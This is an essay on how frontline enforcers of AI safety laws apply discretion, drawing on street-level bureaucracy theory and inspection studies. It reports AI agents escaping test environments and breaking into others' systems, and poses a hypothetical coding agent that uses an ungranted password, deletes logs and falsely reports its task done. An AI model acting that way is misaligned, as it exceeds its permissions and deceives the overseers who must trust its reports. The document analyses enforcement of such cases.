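# Discretion and Inconsistency Among Frontline Enforcers of AI Safety Rules

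## Who applies AI safety rules and what they have to judge

AI safety rules are the laws, codes of practice and company policies meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The newest concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontline enforcers are the people who apply these rules to particular cases, whether they work for a government, an audit firm or the developer itself. They decide, for example, whether a safety test was thorough enough or whether an incident was serious enough to report.

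Researchers have long studied comparable work by food inspectors, building inspectors and bank examiners. The best-known theory, political scientist Michael Lipsky's street-level bureaucracy, holds that the routines and choices of frontline workers become the policy people experience. Enforcement of AI safety rules has hardly any record because the main European enforcement powers are four months old and New York's law has not yet taken effect. Anyone predicting where enforcement will be uneven, or too friendly to the companies, therefore has to rely largely on evidence from those older fields.

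### The duties in force

Three sets of duties matter most in December 2026. The first comes from California's SB 53, which has applied since January and is reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human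 oversight, or a model's escape from control.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of these definitions word for word. The codified article, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also sets up a standing office to receive the reports, makes the large developers pay for that office, and lowers the maximum penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's note, gives the earlier maximums as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present figures.

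In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Where a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, the provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and have it withdrawn from the market. European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text on fines, applies one ceiling to every infringement, including a refusal to hand over information or give access to a model. (Some commentary gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent of turnover for such refusals; the official text contains none.)

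| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a "reasonable belief" | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Who seeks or imposes penalties | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court; the office itself for missing registrations and fees | The Commission, under review by the Court of Justice |
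| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents but let the Attorney General seek these penalties only from large developers, a gap the table does not show.

### Four groups of enforcers

Government evaluators and regulators have the clearest position. In Brussels they work for the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office evaluate a model when a provider's documents do not settle whether it complies, or when the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the terms.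 Before appointing an expert, the Commission looks at shared ownership or staff, and at any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. For an evaluation, it can demand access to the model's weights (its numerical parameters) and to everything the provider's own employees can reach. A provider may object to an expert in writing, but only the Commission can dismiss one, and an objection succeeds only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria.

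An expert's finding has no direct effect on the provider. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for an answer. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The expert therefore writes for several later readers, some of whom will be looking for mistakes.

New York is only now hiring its regulators. The new office, DIGIT, reports to the state's Superintendent of Financial Services and made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The hire was Marc Gilman, the deputy director, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company. In November the Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still recruiting according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates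 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its registration statement, but if its staff conclude that a developer has broken its own safety framework, a penalty follows only if the Attorney General decides to sue.

California has no equivalent of DIGIT. Its Office of Emergency Services, a general disaster agency, reviews reports from developers, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a model or visit a company. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's critique, predicted that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That is slightly overstated, since developers must also file regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, although they write these summaries themselves.

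Third-party auditors work for organisations that are neither the regulated company nor the regulator. SB 53 does not require a developer to hire one. The developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing a new model, but that extent could presumably be nil. A developer that hires an auditor voluntarily chooses the firm, pays it, can decline to renew its contract, and decides what to do about the findings. Legislators have begun to change this. Illinois will require yearly independent audits and California is setting up a registry of auditors, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023.

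Red-teamers try to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that the developer learns of its weaknesses before release. Some are employees of the developer and others are contractors, and the developer can end either arrangement. European law requires this work, which it calls "adversarial testing", but the duty rests on the provider, and individual testers have no standing of their own. A red-teamer who finds a way to extract dangerous instructions from a model reports it to a manager, who may fix the fault, delay the release or accept the risk. The hardest judgement in the job is when to stop, because a week of attempts that finds nothing may mean that the model is safe or that the testing was inadequate.

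Compliance officers are the developer's employees. They turn the law into internal procedures, prepare the filings and decide whether an event counts as an incident that the company must report. The developer can dismiss them, within limits. SB 53 forbids retaliation against a "covered employee" who discloses a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to a superior. The term means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An in-house red-teamer would probably qualify too, but on the plain wording an outside contractor would not. If a covered employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without it. The RAISE Act has no matching section, so staff in New York must rely on the state's general employment law.

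Of the four groups, compliance officers probably have the most influence over what the others see. A regulator who depends on incident reports learns only of the events that someone inside the company has decided to call incidents.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Discretion is the freedom that a rule or its supervision leaves an enforcer to choose among permissible decisions. Much of it comes from the rule's wording. Lawyers distinguish rules, which define a breach in advance, from standards, which leave whoever judges the case to decide what counts as one. A police officer with a radar gun needs little judgement to apply a rule such as a speed limit. To apply a standard such as "drive safely", the officer has to consider the rain, the traffic and the state of the road, and another officer might weigh them differently.

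AI safety law mixes rules and standards. The thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million and the 15-day deadline are rules. "Foreseeable and material risk" and "no meaningful human oversight" are standards. Article 55 of the AI Act requires tests "reflecting the state of the art" and an "adequate level" of cybersecurity, but gives no figure for either. New York's 72-hour deadline is a rule that also depends on a standard, because the clock may start when a developer has learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

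Legislators have a decent reason to write broad standards rather than detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the state laws by the think tank AEI, observes that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to consider each year whether to update definitions such as the one based on 10²⁶ operations. A standard stays useful for longer, but it leaves the official handling a case to make the decision that the legislature would otherwise have made.

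Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and breaks the law if it fails to comply with that framework. An enforcer may therefore have to apply wording that the regulated company drafted and can revise, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. This gives developers an incentive to write vague commitments, because a breach is easier to prove when the framework promises a named test at a fixed point than when it promises only appropriate testing.

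Enforcers also have discretion over which cases to examine and what to do about them. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" for the AI Office, which keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. The policy does not specify how to decide that dialogue has failed. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that companies that signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice can expect more trust, and those that did not can expect more requests for information. It also describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, so the unit has to choose which cases to pursue.

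Competent readers can disagree about whether the AI Act covers an incident, as a current dispute in Brussels shows. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. A lawyer could conclude that internal tests fall outside the Act because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. But Article 55 includes a duty to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use, so another lawyer could conclude that the Act does cover such tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to its questions, according to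 *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Three ways a finding can go wrong

In a hypothetical case, a developer's coding agent is working on a routine internal task. It uses a password that nobody gave it, deletes the log entries that would reveal this, and reports the task as finished. A backup monitor catches it within the hour, and no harm results. Under SB 53, this kind of deception is a critical safety incident only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Two compliance officers read the clause carefully and disagree. One wants to report the deception because an agent that can hide its actions from its developer has part of what it would need to escape control. The other thinks a catastrophe is no more likely than before, because the agent reached only one trivial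 file.

If ten officers examine the same logs separately and five would report the event while five would not, with no pattern in who would report it, the failure is random disagreement. It produces inconsistency, meaning different decisions on cases that are the same in every respect the rule treats as relevant, because the outcome depends on who was on duty. Researchers detect random disagreement by measuring inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different enforcers reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. A more precise definition or a second reader may reduce the disagreement.

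If all ten decline to report because each settles doubts in the employer's favour, the failure is systematic leniency. Because they all agree, a reliability score would not detect the problem, and training newcomers to interpret the rule the same way would entrench it. Exposing it requires comparing their decisions with those of people who have no tie to the company. Possible causes include fatigue, a sincere belief that the strict reading is unfair, and regulatory capture, in which enforcement is steered toward the interests of the regulated party and away from the rule's purpose.

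An officer might also file a false report deliberately. Believing the event is reportable, the officer writes that it happened during a test designed to elicit deception, which would exclude it from the definition. Clearer wording would not help, because the officer understands the clause and has lied about the facts. A back-check, in which someone independently repeats part of the inspection, might catch the lie if the surviving logs show no such test. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances, so a case against the developer could depend on what the officer knew when writing it.

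## What the theory of street-level bureaucracy predicts

The compliance officers in that example had the same clause and the same logs, yet they could disagree, favour their employer or lie. The theory of street-level bureaucracy attributes such outcomes mainly to working conditions and much less to character. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) developed the idea from research on American police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, who dealt with citizens every day, decided a good deal on their own and could change those citizens' lives. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) extended the argument to welfare workers, legal aid lawyers and housing inspectors, and listed the working conditions it depends on.

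### From working conditions to shortcuts

The theory starts from the premise that frontline workers are chronically short of time, staff and information. A police officer who breaks up a bar fight has no time to find out who started it, so arrests both people. Legal aid lawyers with 80 to 100 clients may be working on only a dozen of the cases. An observer in one court that heard both serious and minor charges found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less.

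Hiring more people does not end the shortage, because demand for a free public service tends to grow with the supply. Lipsky compared this to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane attracted more drivers until traffic jammed again. When Boston opened neighbourhood offices called Little City Halls, complaints asking for city services rose by a third. New staff in a welfare or legal aid office mostly take over files that nobody was working on, so the office serves more people but each active case gets about as much time as before.

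Frontline workers also face conflicting goals. Legislators who cannot agree on a programme's purpose often leave the agency to settle the disagreement. Judges have to give every defendant a full hearing and also clear the backlog. Police officers have to keep order and enforce the law, and sometimes an arrest serves one at the expense of the other.

Managers also have trouble telling who is doing the job well. A rise in arrests may reflect better policing, more crime or a change in where officers patrol. Agencies therefore count whatever they can, and staff change how they work to improve the numbers. Lipsky cites Peter Blau's study of an employment agency, where counsellors favoured the applicants who were easiest to place after managers began judging counsellors by placements. Police in Washington, D.C., took pride in a fall in serious crime until a study showed that they were valuing the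 goods taken in most burglaries at under $50, just below the line for a serious offence.

The fifth condition is that most clients cannot go elsewhere, because the law compels them to deal with the agency or because they cannot afford a private doctor or lawyer. The agency therefore loses little by displeasing them. Its staff learn what counts as good work from colleagues and professional standards, and hardly at all from clients.

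Lipsky assumed that most workers in this position still try to do a good job in some way. Since they cannot do all of the work, they develop shortcuts that make it manageable. Some of these shortcuts ration the service. For example, Boston's housing inspectors had to make more than one attempt to reach a tenant who had complained, a rule meant to protect tenants. But inspectors could drop a case after three failed attempts, so some became adept at telephoning when the tenant was unlikely to be home.

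Workers can also choose the easy cases, which Lipsky called creaming. Upward Bound, an American programme of the 1960s that prepared poor students for college, encouraged its local directors to admit high-risk students, but many directors chose students with reasonable grades instead. When a project sent a high proportion of its students to college, nobody could tell whether it had taught them well or selected them carefully.

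A third kind of shortcut is to treat people as types. Carl Hosticka, whose research Lipsky reports, observed lawyers in two legal aid offices working through standard forms as they interviewed clients. In an average interview of 35 minutes, the lawyers interrupted the client 10.4 times and the client interrupted them 3.8 times. Clients had little chance to describe unusual problems, so the lawyers kept finding that most had the usual ones, which seemed to justify the forms. According to the 1969 paper, juvenile court judges relied so heavily on undigested reports from police and probation officers that those officers in effect made the decisions.

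Workers may also privately lower their goals. A teacher who cannot attend to every pupil may decide that the real job is to help a few promising ones. This teacher will not feel negligent and will probably think criticism unfair, because it rests on a goal the teacher has given up. Resignations reinforce the pattern over time. Lipsky observed in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* that idealistic young teachers and lawyers often leave, so agencies keep the people least bothered by the gap between duty and practice.

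Lipsky's claim that such routines become the policy rests on field studies that he and others did in many services, and he picked the cases to illustrate the theory. The studies show that very different kinds of workers take similar shortcuts, but not how common each shortcut is or how much less workers would use it if, say, caseloads halved.

### Why colleagues under the same pressure decide differently

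Lipsky's conditions explain why nearly everyone in an office takes shortcuts, but they are less helpful for explaining why two people at neighbouring desks take opposite ones. *When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka, 2017) offers a way to describe that difference, drawing partly on Zacka's eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the north-eastern United States. On Zacka's first day, the agency had just stopped seeing people without appointments, and a man with two screaming children lost his temper when told. Zacka felt impulses to drop everything and help him, to put him in his place, and to treat the matter as a numbers game and turn to the next task, and acted on the last.

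Zacka describes three types of official who give in to temptations that the job constantly renews: the caregiver, the enforcer and the indifferent. AI evaluators could give in to the same temptations. One might sympathise with a developer's tired safety team and accept a late test, another might set out to catch the company in a lie, and a third might do no more than fill in the template.

Colleagues limit how far officials' decisions diverge. Zacka argues that officials answer to one another where the written rules give no further guidance, and calls this peer-level accountability. Piore (2010), in *Sociology, Street-Level Bureaucracy, and the Management of the Public Sector*, makes a related argument from research on labour inspectors in southern Europe and Latin America. These inspectors have wide discretion, but they exercise it within tacit rules that they develop by discussing cases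 with each other and pass on to recruits. Managers can influence these rules by joining the discussion. Inspectors follow the rules more closely the more they depend on colleagues for approval and support. An evaluator who works for months inside a single company may start to depend on that company's staff for approval instead.

The closest evidence on inspectors comes from *Strict Enforcement or Responsive Regulation?* (Loyens, Schott and Steen, 2019), which revisits interviews and observations from two doctoral projects, one on Dutch veterinary inspectors and the other on Belgian labour inspectors. The veterinary inspectors gave extra time to rule-breakers who seemed hard-working and cooperative, and immediately sanctioned those who talked back. In one Belgian case, labour inspectors returned to find that an employer had still not corrected a severe social fraud violation. They normally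 reported repeat offences of this kind to law enforcement, but they let this one go because the employer seemed to be doing his best to fix some unrelated food safety problems.

Inspectors' views of their own job also affect their decisions. Loyens and colleagues describe a survey of Dutch veterinary inspectors in which those who saw protecting public health as central to their role were more likely to disqualify all the animals immediately when a company broke the rules. Interviews with veterinary inspectors found that some thought most offenders meant well but lacked money or knowledge, and so saw a breach as excusable, while others distrusted everyone on principle and saw the same breach as deliberate.

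A study by Loyens and colleagues suggests that inspectors behave differently when they work alongside others. Belgian labour inspectors working alone often offered employers only a warning for fraud if they paid overdue wages. In joint inspections with other agencies, they almost never made such offers, and their decisions were stricter and more consistent, although nobody had told them to change. The study relied on what inspectors said and did in a few regional offices, so the size of the effect is unknown. Agencies may also send joint teams to the more serious cases, which would explain some of the strictness.

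### Discretion that moves to the designers

Managers can try to reduce this variety by removing the choices that produce it, but this tends to move discretion to the people who design the system. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described this shift in 2002 in agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Computers had taken over the routine decisions, and few officials still met citizens or weighed cases. The discretion now lay with the system's designers, who had to turn the words of the law into categories, thresholds and defaults. Bovens and Zouridis called the result a system-level bureaucracy.

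Paper checklists took some discretion away from Belgian food inspectors. Many inspectors had university degrees, but on site they could only complete the checklist, and back-office employees made the decision. One inspector complained to Loyens of "auto-pilot decision making". The arrangement presumably improved consistency, but if the checklist had no line for something the inspector noticed, the person deciding might never learn of it.

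Researchers disagree about how much discretion frontline staff usually lose. Raone (2013) reviews both sides in *Revisiting Lipsky's Dilemmas*, a study of the inspection services in Belgium's food safety agency. Some scholars think that managerial controls and information technology have largely ended frontline discretion. Others find that staff adapt to the controls or resist them, and keep more freedom than their formal position suggests. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* reports, from a qualitative study, that senior managers have discretion too, and that their use of it can contribute to the confused policy and thin resources that frontline staff have to cope with.

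AI evaluation is well suited to this kind of transfer because software can run much of it. An evaluator who runs a fixed set of test questions and records the score has little left to decide, because someone else has already chosen which dangers the questions cover, how hard to push the model for a harmful answer and what score counts as safe. If those choices are poor, every evaluator who uses the set will be wrong in the same way, and their agreement will make the results look reliable.

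### The case for leaving room

Lipsky thought discretion had value as well as drawbacks. People want a doctor, a judge or a teacher to notice what is unusual about their case, and no rulebook can cover everything that might be unusual.

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan made the fullest argument of this kind about inspection in *Going by the Book* (1982). They were concerned with regulatory unreasonableness, meaning insistence on a rule when compliance would cost a lot and protect almost no one. An inspector who writes up every breach treats a missing label like a missing guard on a machine. Managers at the inspected firm learn to do only what the rule literally requires, stop volunteering information, and put their effort into contesting citations. On this view, a good inspector overlooks small faults to get serious ones fixed.

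Piore's example is labour inspection. In the United States, several specialised agencies enforce workplace rules, and a firm that pays its fine has normally met its responsibility. In France, southern Europe and much of Latin America, a single inspectorate covers the whole labour code, which is far too long to enforce in full. Its inspectors must bring firms into compliance, but they can agree a plan for doing so gradually. Piore thinks this approach could protect workers without bankrupting their employers, though whether it does depends on how managers guide the inspectors.

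Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite turned the idea into a strategy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which pictures enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators begin at the base with persuasion, move up to warnings and fines if a firm refuses to cooperate, and keep a ruinous sanction, such as the loss of a licence, for the top. They move back down when the firm reforms. Most firms should cooperate near the base because they know the penalties will get harsher if they don't, so the regulator can save its scarce staff for the few that hold out.

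The powers of the European Commission's AI Office resemble such a pyramid, with technical dialogue at the base and withdrawal from the market at the top. California's law provides few steps between the developer's own reports and a lawsuit. Its maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, which may be too small a threat to make persuasion effective.

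Responsive regulation also depends on inspectors being able to tell a cooperative firm from one that is merely pleasant to deal with. Loyens and colleagues found that, in practice, it is hard to tell when to become stricter. They also describe how Britain's Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals and care homes, began by expecting inspectors to adapt to each provider. After critics attacked the uneven results, the commission introduced scripted inspections and a national panel to check for consistency. Other studies that Loyens and colleagues cite suggest that such controls encourage box-ticking and reduce inspectors' motivation.

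The dispute is about which facts a rule treats as relevant. If two developers miss the same safety test and only one reports the omission promptly, a responsive regulator may penalise them differently without being inconsistent, because its policy rewards prompt reporting. It would be inconsistent to penalise one company less because its lawyers are friendlier. Outsiders can't tell these two cases apart unless the regulator has written down its reason.

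### Five predictions for AI enforcers

None of this research concerned AI, so applying it requires stating the premises and saying what observation would count against each prediction.

Enforcers will probably find fault with documents more often than with the safety work they describe. This assumes that enforcers lack the time to repeat a developer's tests, that standards such as "reflecting the state of the art" include no figures, and that a missing or late filing is easy to prove and count. New York's law strengthens this tendency because DIGIT can impose fines by itself for a missing registration but not for violating a safety framework. A second team could check the prediction by repeating a sample of the developers' tests. The prediction would be wrong if the first enforcers had already caught most of the serious faults the second team found.

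More staff and more reporting channels should produce more cases, with each getting about as much attention as before. This follows if many reportable events go unreported and managers worry more about a visible backlog than about shallow reviews. An office could easily test this by recording the hours spent on each incident report before and after an expansion.

Audit firms and regulators are each likely to develop their own settled reading of vague clauses if they seldom compare cases. Their staff have to decide every week what "materially increased catastrophic risk" covers, and when the statute does not help, they ask their colleagues. Researchers could test this prediction by giving identical logs to staff from several organisations. Decisions should vary more between organisations than within them. If they vary just as much among colleagues, peer accountability is weaker than Zacka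 and Piore suggest.

A developer that seems cooperative will get milder decisions than a less cooperative one for the same conduct. Enforcers depend on the developer for information, as the Belgian and Dutch inspectors depended on the firms they visited, and they will read intentions into its behavior. The effect should be largest when only one enforcer deals with the developer. An experiment could attach helpful correspondence to half the copies of a case file and grudging correspondence to the rest, and keep the facts of the breach the same.

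The fifth prediction is that standard test suites will reduce disagreement between evaluators but make them share the errors that remain. This assumes that the designers settle the important questions in advance and that evaluators lack both the time and the authority to depart from the suite. Evaluators who share an error will still agree with each other, so a fair test of the prediction requires running a second, separately designed suite on the same models.

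### Whether the theory fits a few rich companies

Lipsky warned that his analysis depends on the working conditions it describes. He noted that legal aid lawyers would behave differently if their office limited each of them to four or five cases at a time. Enforcers of AI safety rules deal with only a handful of companies, which are among the richest in the world, and this difference in conditions affects some of the theory's predictions more than others.

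The small number of companies weakens the comparison with a crowded court. An outside expert who evaluates one model for the Commission has no queue of other cases. But Lipsky's point about demand applied to the quality of a service as well as its quantity. Testing a single model can take any amount of time, so the expert may still have too little time to test it thoroughly. Offices that receive incident reports fit the original theory more closely, since they cannot control how many arrive.

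The wealth of the regulated party matters more. Lipsky's clients were mostly poor, knew less about the system than the official did, and could seldom mount a challenge. A frontier developer can afford to contest every finding, knows its model better than any visiting official, and largely controls what the official sees. Lipsky noticed that officials work differently when they expect outsiders to examine the result, and the Commission's staff must expect a written reply from the developer and possibly a review by the Court of Justice. That may make them more careful, but it also gives them a reason to prefer findings they can prove from a document over judgements about whether a test was good enough, which strengthens the first prediction.

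The largest departure is that some companies can choose their enforcer, a power Lipsky's clients lacked. Under an auditee-pays model, the audited company selects and pays its own auditor. A welfare worker who cuts corners harms the client, who at least notices. But when an auditor cuts corners, the developer may save money and trouble, so neither of them has much reason to object. The loss falls on members of the public, who have no way of knowing what the auditor skipped.

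Housing inspection is probably a better parallel than welfare, because an inspector deals with both the tenant who complains and the landlord who owns the building. Lipsky remarked that inspectors may sympathise with landlords even though nothing in the agency's formal structure encourages it. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract does have an incentive to sympathise with the client. The favour that Lipsky saw shown to agreeable clients could then extend to paying clients in general, which fits the theory of capture better than the theory of coping.

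| Prediction | Government staff | Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Documents get more scrutiny than practice | Holds, and the prospect of a court challenge strengthens it | Holds, since checking documents is cheap and unlikely to upset the client |
| More staff means more cases, not deeper ones | Holds for offices that receive incident reports; doubtful for evaluations of a few models | Fails where a contract fixes the number of cases |
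| Each organisation develops its own reading of vague clauses | Holds | Holds, probably more strongly if competing firms keep their methods private |
| Cooperative developers get milder decisions | Holds, especially where one agency acts alone | Changes into leniency toward whoever pays |
| Standard tests make errors common to all | Holds once evaluators share a suite | Holds on the same condition |

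Compliance officers and in-house red-teamers deal with only one company, so they cannot favour a cooperative developer over a difficult one. But they work alongside the company's own engineers, lawyers and product managers, and by Piore's reasoning those colleagues' approval will shape the tacit rules. The prediction about local meanings should therefore apply especially strongly to them. Two developers with identical logs could reach opposite conclusions about whether an incident is reportable, with all the staff at each company sincerely agreeing on its answer.

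## Shortcuts visible in inspection records

Inspection records can show how common some of Lipsky's coping shortcuts are, which field studies could not. Agencies log when each visit took place, who made it and what they recorded. Researchers can check thousands of these records to see whether visits and findings follow the rule or the inspector's convenience. The evidence comes from factories and restaurants, and most of the effects are modest. Inspectors arrive some weeks later than they should, or record 3 to 18 percent fewer violations than they otherwise would. The gaps are larger where a finding would change a restaurant's public grade.

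### Visits that depend on the drive

In *Coping practices and the spatial dimension of authority design*, Kaplaner and Steinebach analysed 2,298 inspections of 801 industrial plants in the German state of Baden-Württemberg between 2013 and 2020. The plants fall under the European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive. The state ranks each plant's risk by the substances it uses, the sensitivity of its surroundings and the likely consequences of an accident. The rank sets the interval between visits at one year for high-risk plants, two for medium and three for low.

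Kaplaner and Steinebach used those intervals to separate convenience from sensible targeting. They measured how many days early or late each visit was, compared with that plant's own due date, and looked at how this varied with the plant's risk rank and the driving time from the responsible office. A simple count of visits would have revealed little, because the law requires inspectors to visit dangerous plants more often. Risky plants should have received the earlier visits if inspectors were using their leeway to prevent harm, and nearby plants should have received them if inspectors were saving time.

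Nearby plants were visited sooner. With risk held constant, each extra hour of driving delayed a visit by 17 to 21 days, depending on the statistical model. The result held after accounting for inspectors who combine several visits in one trip. In a few models the estimate falls just short of statistical significance, but all the estimates point in the same direction.

The researchers had also expected inspectors to give high-risk plants more priority than the law required, but relative to their due dates, these plants were visited 51 to 77 days later than low-risk ones. The gap is less serious than it sounds, because further analysis traced it to early visits at low-risk plants, not late visits at high-risk ones. The three-year interval for low-risk plants gives inspectors more chances to visit early. These plants may also be quicker to inspect, in which case inspectors were choosing easy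 cases, but the data do not include how long visits took.

The median visit was on time, and the average one was less than ten days late. Distance and risk together explain only about 2 percent of the variation in timing, although the driving effect adds up to about 39 days between the nearest and farthest plants. The analysis leaves out plants that inspectors visited once and never returned to, which may be the worst cases of neglect, because calculating an interval requires two visits.

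Kaplaner and Steinebach also found that each additional plant awaiting a visit in a district was associated with about one more day of delay. That fits Lipsky's view that workload drives coping, but they calculated workload from the same visit dates as the delays. A district that fell behind for any reason would show both a higher workload and longer delays.

Their suggested remedies would change the inspectors' situation without relying on them to be more conscientious. One is to choose the next plant to inspect at random, while allowing for risk. Another is to move offices closer to the plants. By their calculation, moving the Tübingen office to Biberach would cut its driving time by 36 percent. Nobody has tested either remedy there.

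Enforcers of AI rules will seldom need to drive far, but some evidence takes much more effort to obtain than the rest. Someone can read a developer's safety framework in an afternoon, while repeating one of the developer's tests requires access to the model, computing time and specialist staff. An agency that set due dates by risk and logged when it completed each check could repeat the German analysis, using the effort each check requires instead of driving distance.

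### The inspector's day

Inspectors may also arrive on time and then look less carefully. Ibanez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied 12,017 food safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska; Camden County, New Jersey; and Lake County, Illinois. On average, a visit lasted about an hour and the inspector cited 2.4 violations. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so an unusually strict inspector or a consistently dirty kitchen could not account for the results.

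They also separated critical violations, which contribute directly to illness or injury, from noncritical ones such as improper use of gloves.

| Circumstance of the visit | All violations cited | Critical | Noncritical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hour the inspector has already spent inspecting that day | 3.7% fewer | 2.9% fewer (weak evidence) | 4.3% fewer |
| Visit likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time | 5.0% fewer | No clear effect | 6.3% fewer |
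| Each violation cited at the previous establishment | 1.7% more | 1.9% more | 1.6% more |
| Previous establishment had clearly got worse | 8.2% more | 7.6% more (weak evidence) | 8.2% more |
| Inspector has been to this establishment before | 10.8% fewer | 10.7% fewer | 9.7% fewer |

Ibanez and Toffel distinguish tiredness from the wish to go home by how fast inspectors worked. With each hour of earlier inspecting, visits became 3.1 percent shorter and inspectors cited fewer violations per hour on site, apparently because they noticed less or wrote less down. When a visit might run past the end of the shift, it was 4.3 percent shorter, but inspectors cited violations at nearly the same pace. They seem to have stopped sooner and missed mostly minor items.

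The effect of the previous establishment is stranger, since its hygiene has no bearing on the next one. Inspectors who had just seen a restaurant deteriorate cited about 8 percent more violations at their next stop, but they were not correspondingly lenient after seeing one improve. The study suggests that a bad visit may sour an inspector's mood or change their view of how seriously restaurants in general take the rules, but the records don't show which explanation is correct.

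Inspectors might also have scheduled dirtier restaurants earlier in the day, which would look like tiredness in the data. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, an earlier draft of the paper, checked this against the number of violations at each establishment's previous inspection. Inspectors visited establishments with worse histories very slightly later in the day, so the ordering would have hidden a tiredness effect rather than created one. Visits at risk of overrunning also tended to be to establishments with worse histories, with an average of 3.1 earlier violations against 2.3 for other visits.

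It is harder to accept Ibanez and Toffel's assumption that inspectors may miss violations but never invent or exaggerate them, which lets them treat every extra citation as better detection. They argue that an inspector needs evidence to cite anything, and the inspectors they interviewed agreed. That is plausible for the temperature of a refrigerator, but less so for a standard such as an "adequate level" of cybersecurity. An evaluator still annoyed with the last developer could call a borderline measure inadequate, and the extra findings would then reflect harshness rather than care.

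The paper estimates that inspectors would cite 11 percent more violations, or about one more in every four inspections, if agencies eliminated the effects of the daily schedule and doubled those of the previous visit. No agency could realistically do both, since doubling the second effect would mean giving inspectors the alertness they have after inspecting a bad restaurant. The draft put the gain from removing tiredness alone at 3.1 percent, and from removing the end-of-shift effect at 1.4 percent. Agencies could achieve part of that gain by limiting or evening out the number of inspections per day, which the paper says would often add no cost.

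Their estimates of the effect on public health are much less certain. In the most optimistic one, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fall by 44 percent nationwide. That figure depends on a 2003 study by Jin and Leslie, which found 20 percent fewer such admissions after Los Angeles began posting restaurant grades. *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* later challenged the Los Angeles result with more than five times as much hospital data. The scheduling estimates don't depend on that result.

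### What a newly assigned inspector finds

The last row of the table shows the largest difference that applied to both kinds of violation. Inspectors who returned to an establishment cited almost 11 percent fewer violations than on their first visit, and haste was evidently not the reason, because they stayed about 8 percent longer. They may have spent the time talking to a manager they now knew, or have stopped checking areas that were clean last time.

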